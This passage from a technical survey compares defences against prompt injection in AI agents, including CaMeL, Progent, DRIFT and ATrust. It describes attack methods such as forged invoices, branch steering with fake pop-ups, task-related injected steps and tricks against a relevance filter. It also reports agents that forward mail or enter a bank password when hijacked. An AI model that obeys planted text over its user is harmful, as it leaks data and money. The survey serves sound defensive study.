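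It is less clear how much useful work such estimates would save. *Sightline* (2026) tests a rival method by counting the needless labels it removes. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of these labels and missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. It let none of the attacker's calls past an integrity policy, whereas GIF and two other methods let through an average of 0.3 to 1.0 calls. Half of the needless labels remained, so a long conversation would still become tainted, though later.

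### Comparing the action with the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines tracking with a second kind of check just before a tool runs. The path check keeps a graph of which data went into which calls and looks for a route from secret or untrusted data to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it cuts the route, usually by blocking the call. The effect check lists what the call would do, to which target and for how long, and compares this with permissions derived from the user's request. Only the authenticated request can grant permissions, so nothing on a web page can widen them.

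Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a strict version in which the final call must pass both checks. All their experiments used a looser version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. The experiments therefore did not test how useful the strict version would be.

The looser version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of the time against the three models tested, down from 48%, 99.8% and 100%, and utility fell by at most three percentage points. In a small adaptive test, attackers had up to 50 tries at each of 30 goals outside the user's request. They reached 21 goals against the undefended agent and none against PACE, though with only 30 goals the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

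In a further experiment on a subset of cases, each check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack. But with only the path check, utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6%, because so many harmless calls had some untrusted ancestor. Utility was 64.6% with only the effect check and 67.2% with the full system. So most of PACE's usefulness comes from comparing the action with the request rather than from tracking where the data came from.

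Li and colleagues also tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. On all three models, more attacks succeeded against FIDES than against the undefended agent (40% compared with 19% on one of them). A rule that only blocks calls shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack, so the labels or policies probably didn't suit the benchmark, which shows how much the defense depends on them.

### Who may raise a label

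Even with precise tracking, some untrusted data has to influence consequential actions, and some confidential data has to leave the system. Security researchers call allowing the first endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, and allowing the second declassification, which expands who may read the data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that labels may make agents unusable unless someone finds rules for doing both safely and automatically.

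One ground for endorsement is that the data is too small to do much harm. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options at most log₂ *n*. An email that can only select one of 200 suppliers on file has at most about 7.6 bits of influence and can't introduce a thief's account number. But a single bit is enough to do harm if the question was whether the invoice is genuine. Small answers also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million possibilities. In FIDES, combining the labels of twenty such answers gives the same label as one answer, because the label records the type of the data and not the amount. A policy that relies on small answers should therefore count them.

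A stronger reason to trust data is that ordinary code has checked it against something the outsider couldn't have written. A mail server can authenticate a sender's address. A program can compare the account number in the email with the one in the supplier file, and if they match, the payment can use the trusted copy from the file.

The user can also decide, but the system must be sure the decision came from the user. Microsoft gives a policy for messages to a team channel. If the conversation is trusted, the agent may send the message even to people who couldn't read the source before, because the policy assumes the user wanted this. If the conversation is untrusted, the agent sends the message only if all channel members may already read its content. Otherwise the software asks the user and shows who would gain access. Researchers call this robust declassification. A planted order can't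 trigger the release, because reading it makes the conversation untrusted. The assumption about the user's wishes can still be wrong, since models misunderstand requests even when no input is malicious.

Some systems leave the decision to another language model, such as the small judge in GIF. The judge in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) compares an outgoing text with every protected record that may have gone into it and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". Such a judge can allow a harmless paraphrase that a fixed rule would stop. But an attacker may have shaped the text it checks, so it has the same weaknesses as the learned filters that adaptive attackers have already broken.

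Neither untrusted text nor an agent that has read it can establish that the text is trustworthy. An email saying that the accounts department has verified the new account number is still untrusted. If the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had and then enters the new account in the supplier file, the entry is labeled trusted because of that call.

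## How can reading untrusted text be separated from acting?

Privilege separation has untrusted text read by a part of the system that can't take consequential actions, whereas labels restrict what an agent may do after reading it. FIDES combines the two, but separation also works without labels and is much older than AI agents.

### A login server in two parts

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied the idea to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The OpenSSH server needs superuser rights, which let it do anything on the machine, to authenticate users and open their sessions. It also has to process data that strangers send over the network. When one program did both jobs, a single bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

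The researchers split the server into two processes. One has no privileges and handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the other process, called the monitor, which checks the request against a table of what is allowed at that stage of the login. The monitor also reveals as little as possible. For example, it will sign a message with the server's private key but never hands over the key. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gains very little. The split contained flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that were still unknown when the programmers made the split.

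This works because the monitor is small enough to check carefully and accepts only a few kinds of request. In an agent, the privileged part is usually a language model that plans the task, and any text it reads might redirect it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text away from the planning model entirely. Simon Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, divides an assistant into three parts:

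- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker may control it at any time.
- The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and carries data between the models.

As in FIDES, the privileged model handles untrusted text only through variable names. To summarise an email, it has the controller fetch the email as $VAR1, has the quarantined model summarise $VAR1 as $VAR2, and has the controller display $VAR2.

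In OpenSSH, the exposed process makes requests that the monitor grants or refuses. Willison's quarantined model can't make requests and only supplies values that the privileged model requested.

Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use the summary to deceive the user, perhaps with an instruction to paste a block of scrambled private data into a website.

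Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another problem, which Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's email address from the meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the privileged model will have the document sent there without seeing the address.

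### CaMeL: the plan as a program

The Google DeepMind system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a program. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the bookkeeper's request to pay the supplier's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = find_latest_invoice(supplier="Our supplier")
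amount = ask_quarantined("Find the amount due", email, type=Number)
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", email, type=Text)
send_payment(to=account, amount=amount)
```

CaMeL would handle the request in six steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It accepts only a restricted version of the programming language Python, which makes it easier to follow each value through the program.
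3. When the mail tool returns the email, the interpreter attaches capabilities to it. These are tags that record where the email came from and who may read it, much like the labels in information-flow control.
4. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number in the requested formats.
5. The interpreter records that both values came from the email, so they inherit its tags.
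6. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter checks that tool's policy against the arguments and their tags. It then makes the payment, refuses it or asks the user.

If the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the system won't forward anything. The privileged model finished the program before the system opened the email, and no line of the program forwards mail. At worst, the order makes the quarantined model return a wrong value.

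If the email contains a thief's account number, the program runs as written, with the thief's number in `account`. As with FIDES, only a policy that checks the account number can prevent the theft. A better program would take the account number from the company's supplier file, but the privileged model would have to write the program that way without having read the email.

Someone therefore has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this work as a limitation, along with the risk that users will tire of approving actions. It also says that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

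### CaMeL on AgentDojo

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured attack success with and without CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo. They divided each workplace's tools among several agents and had a coordinator assign the work. They used no policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone.

Across five models, with 949 attack cases each, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate for GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model without CaMeL, fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The few remaining attacks succeeded because one agent had passed a stranger's text to another as part of an instruction. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so AgentDojo's static attacks can't show how much CaMeL would help a strong model against a better attacker.

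Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show the effect of policies more clearly in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each on CaMeL, with its policy checks off and on. Some runs with attacks did not finish, and the last column excludes them.

| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
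| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The completion rates have wide margins of error because there are so few tasks, but both models lost nearly half their utility. That seems a large loss for stopping five attacks in 622 runs. However, AgentDojo hardly tests for false data, the threat that most requires policies.

Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attacker needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For instance, an attacker can't steal money through the payment tool if the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. Writing the plan in advance defeats nearly all of these attacks. The other 47 cases are more informative because the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs.

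In one exception, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call every tool and let the file determine which ones to run. The agent followed this plan throughout, but the plan gave the attacker access to all the tools.

Reported task completion rates for CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival system, describes a run of CaMeL's released code in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks (30%). GPT-5.5 with no defence completed 89% of these tasks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

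Differences in the models, the policies and how the researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark could all contribute to the gap. The connection matters because CaMeL's program has to process each tool's output before the privileged model has seen any. An ordinary agent can work out a format from the output itself, but for CaMeL someone has to document the format of every tool's results in advance, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did for their tests.

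### Exceptions written in advance

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which allows exceptions to its policies. The privileged model can write into the plan that a particular piece of untrusted data is allowed to determine a payment, but it must do so before the agent reads the data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, about as many as CaMeL did with its policies off.

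Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is essentially the forged invoice problem, in which tracking the origin of data can't distinguish a forged invoice from a genuine one. Removing the exceptions blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from completing the task when the file is genuine. Doing so lowered utility by 10 to 13 percentage points in the two models tested.

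The researchers also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program skips a step because of a secret value, a variable that the step would have changed may reveal something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't tag that variable. Untrusted text can also lose its tag when the program inserts it into a longer text. These are flaws in CaMeL's interpreter, not in the idea of separation. Computer-checked proofs rule out this kind of flaw in Randori's interpreter.

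### Letting numbers and choices through

Sometimes the privileged model can't do its job without learning something about the untrusted text. An agent that fixes software bugs, for instance, has to know where the bug is, and that information is in a stranger's bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, let the quarantined model pass on four types of value:

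- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer has written

The quarantined model can't pass free text to the privileged model, because the text could contain an instruction. It can still store text in a variable for later use, as in Willison's design, but the privileged model can't read that text.

With this method, a developer designs the boundary once for a particular application, whereas CaMeL has a model write a new program for each request. The agent doesn't need the user's approval while it runs. Jacob and colleagues built three such agents and compared them with undefended versions.

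| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping agent has to find and buy a product that matches the user's description. An attacker posts a review claiming that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page at once. In the defended version, the quarantined model gives each review two numerical scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. One malicious review has little effect on a median, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can control it.

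The shopping result provides little evidence about whether two numbers can replace a review. The benchmark's products had no reviews until the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. Its score depends on whether the purchase matches the user's request, so an agent that ignored reviews might have done as well.

The scheduling agent exchanges emails with someone to arrange a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and passes on only the times that person suggests, chosen from a fixed set of hourly slots. It stores the meeting description as hidden text, which goes straight into the user's calendar. The attacker wanted the agent to reveal the user's other appointments, but the quarantined model has no access to them. However, the calendar now contains a stranger's text, so any agent that reads it later should treat the description as untrusted.

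The bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness. The quarantined model reads the bug report, searches a read-only copy of the code, and passes only a file number and some line numbers to the privileged model, which then has to repair the code without a description of the bug. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to this missing context. The defended score also appears to come from runs that included an attack, which may sometimes have misled the quarantined model.

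Restricting types stops planted instructions much better than it stops false data. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media opinions. An attacker could mislead it by flooding social media with negative posts, even if the agent sees only numbers. The forged invoice would cause a similar problem, because its bank account number could cross the boundary as a whole number. A long enough number could even encode a sentence, so developers should limit the range of numbers allowed.

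### Keeping applications apart

Another option is to separate apps from each other. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each third-party app in an assistant its own model and memory. A trusted hub sends the user's request to the right app. Apps can communicate only through the hub, in fixed formats and with the user's permission. If an email app unexpectedly asks for a file from the user's cloud drive, the hub can warn the user. The extra steps increased running time by less than 30% for three quarters of the test queries.

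This isolation does not separate reading from acting within an app. A malicious email could still hijack the email app, which both reads and sends mail. Wu and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope, although IsolateGPT asks the user before an app sends a message. The system is therefore better at keeping an attack from spreading than at preventing the first hijacking.

### What an attacker can still change

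Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the system always stays within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that specifies which tools run, and in what order, for any results the tools might return.

The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so a cleverer injection doesn't weaken it. But it holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, and users sometimes paste in text from strangers. It also doesn't cover the values in the plan, so an attacker may be able to supply a false account number, corrupt a summary or influence which branch of the plan the program takes.

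Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this last attack "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to desktop tasks, where the privileged model writes a plan without seeing the screen. Websites often show cookie pop-ups, so a plan may include an instruction to find one and click on it. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie pop-up. The quarantined model returned the ad's position, and the agent, without departing from its plan, clicked on the ad and went to the attacker's site.

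Policies are difficult to apply here because a click specifies only a position on the screen, with nothing like a payment's recipient for a policy to check. The same click might close a pop-up or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried two other safeguards. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other asked another model to verify the answer. The code check blocked some of the fake pop-ups but missed other versions. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels defeated both safeguards, even at settings that often rejected harmless content.

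### When the next step depends on the text

A fixed plan works well when the user's request already determines the steps, but it is much harder to write when the agent has to find out what to do as it goes. For desktop tasks, the privileged model has to anticipate what might be on the screen, such as a browser that is already open or a button that has moved. AgentDojo plans averaged about five tool calls and four branches, while the best desktop plans of Foerster and colleagues averaged 41 calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each desktop plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

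These plans were tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the separated system completed 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked, and some actions, such as paying an invoice, can't safely be repeated. The privileged model's planning ability affected the results much more than the choice of model for reading the screen, so better planners should narrow the gap with the undefended system.

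Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern on AssetOpsBench, an industrial equipment maintenance benchmark. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned those for nearby dates instead. The program carried on with the wrong data because it had no step to check them.

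FIDES chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to results that are safe to reveal to the planner. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to the desktop, where its success rates were similar to CaMeL's. But because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL.

It is hard to write a program in advance that handles everything an email might say, as a small change to the invoice example shows. Suppose the supplier's email explains that this invoice replaces an earlier one, which the company has already paid. A bookkeeper would look up the earlier payment and pay only the difference. CaMeL's four-line program would pay the full amount, because the privileged model wrote it without a step for replacement invoices and never receives the explanation. The model could have written a program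 that let the email's contents determine which tools to use next, but in the banking test, a program like that gave the attacker access to every tool.

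## Can the boundary of trust adapt to the task as it unfolds?

The supplier's note that one invoice replaces another helps only if the bookkeeper's assistant can act on it. Many ordinary tasks also depend on instructions from someone other than the user. A shop's website requires customers to log in before paying, a bank emails a one-time code, and a repository's build guide lists the commands to run. An agent that ignores these instructions can't finish the job.

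Fixed plans work badly for such steps, so several research groups have built defences whose limits depend on the task or change while the agent works.

### Tasks that need a stranger's instructions

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, require this. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must find and follow along the way. For example, a payment above $500 triggers a message that the bank has emailed a one-time code. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo.

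The benchmark pairs these tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. It plants text only where an outsider could plausibly put it, which on a web page means the advertising banner and not the owner's text.

CaMeL, which commits to a program before it reads anything, let no attacks through but completed none of the 60 tasks with any model. Without a defense, the GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks. It completed only 10% with the PIGuard filter and none with ProtectAI's, because the filters couldn't distinguish the helpful instructions from the planted ones.

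Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all current defences are far from ready for real use. But their set-up makes the defences look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so defences that rely on asking got no credit for it. Some of the "helpful" instructions are also arguably not helpful. One is an email from a friend recommending a coupon site that requests the address of the user's shopping account. A cautious person might well delete that email, but a defence that did so could fail the task.

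The researchers acknowledge that the attacks are weak by current standards. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks tailored to the scenarios raised these rates only to 5.6% and 3.0%. AgentDyn is therefore a better test of how much useful work a defence prevents than of how much safety it adds.

### A policy written for one request

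Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, developed at Google, writes a new policy for every request:

1. A language model receives the user's request, the descriptions of the tools, and whatever context the developer has decided to trust. It sees no emails, web pages or file contents from outsiders.
2. The model writes a policy that states which tool calls this task may need and what their arguments may be, with a reason for each rule that a person can check.
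3. Ordinary code compares every call the agent proposes with the policy. If the code refuses a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send an email only if it comes from Alice's account, goes to an address at her company, and has "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deleting emails because the task doesn't require it. Unlike CaMeL's program, the policy doesn't fix the order of the steps, so the agent can react to what it reads as long as it makes only permitted calls.

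The quality of the policy depends on what the model knows. If the developer trusts the company's address list, the model can restrict mail to Alice's own team instead of allowing everyone at the company. But each extra item of trusted context is another place to hide an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain one. Their prototype also trusts file names, so if Alice saves an attachment under the name its sender gave it, the sender's words enter the policy model's input.

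In a test of 20 office tasks, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with the Conseca prototype. It completed about as many (12.2) under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that blocked all changes.

The security test used one planted email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

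Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a limit related to that exception. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy model can't determine which actions to allow, because it isn't permitted to read the email.

The bookkeeper's request is easier. If the developer includes the supplier file in the trusted context, the model can write a rule that allows payments only to the account on file. This works only if the developer thinks to include the file and the model writes the rule.

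### Rules that change during a run

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can handle a task like the manager's email because it revises its policy as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do what Alice's to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

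The same model could be fooled into adding a permission for an attacker. Progent therefore treats additions and restrictions differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A solver, which is ordinary software for checking logical formulas, tests this condition. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval from the user or from a rule set up in advance. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever it reads.

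On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything, alone cut it to 2.5%. In the main test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion. The approval step therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how rarely AgentDojo's fixed attacks got a harmful rule into the policy. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so asking a person would be practical. But the user would have to tell a permission request prompted by Alice's to-do list from one prompted by an attacker's email.

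The forged invoice could get through without any approval. The bookkeeper's request doesn't state the supplier's account number, so the first policy might allow a payment to any account. After the agent reads the forged email, the model may propose restricting payments to the account number in that email. Restrictions take effect automatically, so the policy would then allow payments only to the thief. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

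*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with AgentDyn, lets a language model approve some expansions without asking the user. Before the agent reads anything, a planner lists the expected tool calls and the conditions their arguments must meet. If the agent later departs from the list, a validator allows calls that only read data. If a call would change data or contact someone, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request, and DRIFT checks with the user if it doesn't. A third component, the isolator, removes conflicting instructions from tool results before they reach the agent's memory.

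The researchers added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, which shows what the flexibility costs.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and argument checks | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| With the validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| With the validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The validator recovered three quarters of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate. The isolator brought the rate back down, but it is a learned filter, and without it Li and colleagues' flexible version was less safe than the rigid one.

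Allowing all reading is also risky, because a request to read something can carry data out. In the EchoLeak attack, a request for an image carried the secret out. If DRIFT classes opening a web page as reading, an attacker could steal data the same way.

### Admitting what the task needs

ATrust, introduced by Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, changes the set of trusted information instead of the permissions. The set *E* starts with only the user's request *q*:

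*E*₀ = *q*

At step *t*, the agent calls a tool and receives an observation, such as a web page. A small language model, the admission model, splits the observation into segments and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. It makes this judgement in light of the tool call and everything in the set so far. ATrust condenses the related segments, removing greetings and other padding, and appends them:

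*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + the condensed related segments of observation *t*

The agent uses the enlarged set as context when choosing its next action. If a shop's page says that checkout needs a code from the user's inbox, that sentence joins the set, and the email containing the code then counts as related too. An advertisement on the same page stays out, whether or not it contains an attack.

With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37%. The table below compares it with other defences on the same model and benchmark. The Progent row comes from AgentDyn's own tests and the rest from Zhang and Lu. AuthGraph, another 2026 system, uses two graphs to match the provenance of data with what the user authorised.

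| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

ATrust let through more attacks than any of the other defences but was the only one that didn't reduce utility. It completed six more of the 60 tasks than the undefended agent, but in AgentDyn's tests, repeating the user's request after each tool call produced the same gain. ATrust completed 20 more tasks than DRIFT, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

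One of Zhang and Lu's examples shows where such differences come from. A user with $1,810 in the bank asks the agent to set aside enough for the electricity bill and send Alice the rest. The electricity company's page contains a billing form and a planted demand to "authorise" the agent on another site. Under DRIFT, the agent entered the user's bank password on the attacker's site. PIGuard removed the whole page, so the agent guessed that the bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710. ATrust removed the planted demand but kept the form, and the agent found that the bill was $156.90 and sent the right amount.

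Several of the five models are old. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. The newest, Kimi-K2.5, dates from early 2026, and ATrust lowered the success rate of attacks on it from 11.65% to 1.30%. Sonnet 4.5 with no defence resisted the same benchmark's attacks better than GPT-4o did with ATrust. The results therefore don't show how much ATrust would add to a current model facing stronger attacks.

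The admission model is an obvious target, since any text it marks as related becomes trusted. Zhang and Lu tested two attacks on it, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Adding a statement before each injection that the surrounding sources were trusted and useful raised the attack success rate from 3.61% to 12.11%. Using an automated method to rewrite the injections instead raised it to 8.26%. Both rates are far below the 50.19% without a defence, but one added sentence was enough to more than triple the rate, and a determined attacker would try others.

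When the researchers stopped ATrust's trusted set from growing and judged every observation against the request alone, the attack success rate rose from 3.61% to 14.04%, while utility under attack fell only from 46.2% to 42.6%. The growing set therefore mainly improved security, perhaps because information about the task's progress makes it easier for the model to detect demands that don't belong.

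They also replaced their admission model, which has four billion parameters, with general-purpose models not trained for this task. The rate rose to 23.74% with GPT-4o-mini and 35.06% with the much larger Qwen3-Coder, so the training matters a great deal. The training used 1,030 examples, some with harmless irrelevant text mixed in and some with planted instructions such as unauthorised transfers. The model may therefore have learned to recognise attacks, as a filter does, as well as to judge relevance, and the experiments don't separate these two skills.

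### When the planted text is relevant

ATrust assumes that planted text has nothing to do with the user's task. Zhang and Lu argue that injected instructions usually serve some other goal, which makes them "inherently" irrelevant. This is true of most attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but only because the benchmarks' designers chose those goals, and an attacker can pick one close to what the user wants.

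The best test of this assumption comes from Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*. They gave a language model the user's task and the correct next step, and had it write instructions that would make the step slightly wrong or harmful. For example, when the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to a certain account, one attack moves the payment to the next day and another raises it to 51. For comparison, they used the benchmarks' original attacks, such as an order to change the user's password. All the attacks were undisguised instructions, and none was adapted to a particular model.

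The table gives the share of AgentDyn test positions where at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original attacks | Slightly wrong step | Harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
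| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |

Models that almost never followed an unrelated order often followed a related one, even Meta-SecAlign, despite its training. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because a related attack counted as a success if the agent made the wrong tool call, while an original attack had to change the state of the simulated environment. Many of the wrong steps would do little damage, such as starring the wrong repository on GitHub. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without reasoning and Opus 5 with little, and models often resist injections better when they reason at length. The attack writer also knew the exact task, which the author of a random web page would not. But someone who sends a company a forged invoice has a good idea of what the recipient's assistant will do with it.

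Gong and colleagues tested models without added defences, so nobody has yet measured how well ATrust resists such attacks. It may well do poorly, because an admission model that keeps whatever the task needs has little basis for rejecting an amount or a date in a payment task.

The forged invoice is an even harder case because it contains no instruction. The assistant needs an account number to make the payment, and the email supplies one. Even a perfectly accurate admission model would mark the thief's number as related and add it to the trusted set, because relevance depends on what the task needs, and a forger can supply that as easily as the real supplier can.

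Once the number is in the set, ATrust keeps no label showing that an outsider wrote it. In information-flow control terms, ATrust endorses data because it is useful. The admission model also evaluates later observations against the enlarged set, so one wrong admission could make related falsehoods look more relevant.

An agent's exposure to attack depends on how much of the task the user leaves to outside content. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details, such as changing an address to the one given. In the second, the user states the action but a detail comes from elsewhere, such as paying the bill in a file. In the third, the user leaves the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, AgentDojo's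 standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 64% or less in each of the other groups.

Progent and DRIFT did not show this pattern, and attacks against them succeeded in at most 11% of cases in any group. But Ma and colleagues explain that on many tasks with an open action, the two systems allow only tools that read data. The agent then can't make a payment for an attacker or for the user.

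They also tested ROPE, a system from an overlapping team, which allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. ROPE would block the thief's account number, however relevant it was. It would presumably also block the real supplier's number if that came from an email, as a strict integrity policy does.

A defence can use relevance to decide what the agent reads and still require a separate check before a value determines a consequential action. Before the agent uses a one-time code, a conventional program could check that the agent had just requested one and that the email came from the bank's authenticated address. For the replacement invoice, the assistant could read the supplier's explanation, check it against the company's own payment records, which the sender can't edit, and pay the difference to the account on file.

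## How far should an agent trust messages from other agents?

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In the invoice example, a coordinator might take the bookkeeper's request, have a mail agent find the invoice, and have a payment agent send the money. Each agent reads text from the other agents as well as from people, files and websites.

Messages from other agents are unusual inputs because an agent may have reason both to obey them and to be suspicious of them. The payment agent is supposed to do what the coordinator asks, since the coordinator acts for the bookkeeper. But the coordinator's message may repeat something the mail agent read in a stranger's email. The payment agent would be useless if it ignored other agents, but if it trusted everything they wrote, anyone who could get text in front of one agent could influence all of them.

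### How a summary loses its label

Suppose a thief sends the forged invoice, and the company's software labels email bodies as untrusted but doesn't pass labels between agents:

1. The coordinator asks the mail agent for this month's invoice from the supplier.
2. The mail agent opens the thief's email, and its software labels the body as untrusted.
3. The mail agent writes a summary: the supplier is owed $4,200, payable to its new account, with the number. Nothing in the wording shows that the number came from outside the company.
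4. The coordinator's software sees a message from a known internal agent and labels it as trusted. The warning is now gone.
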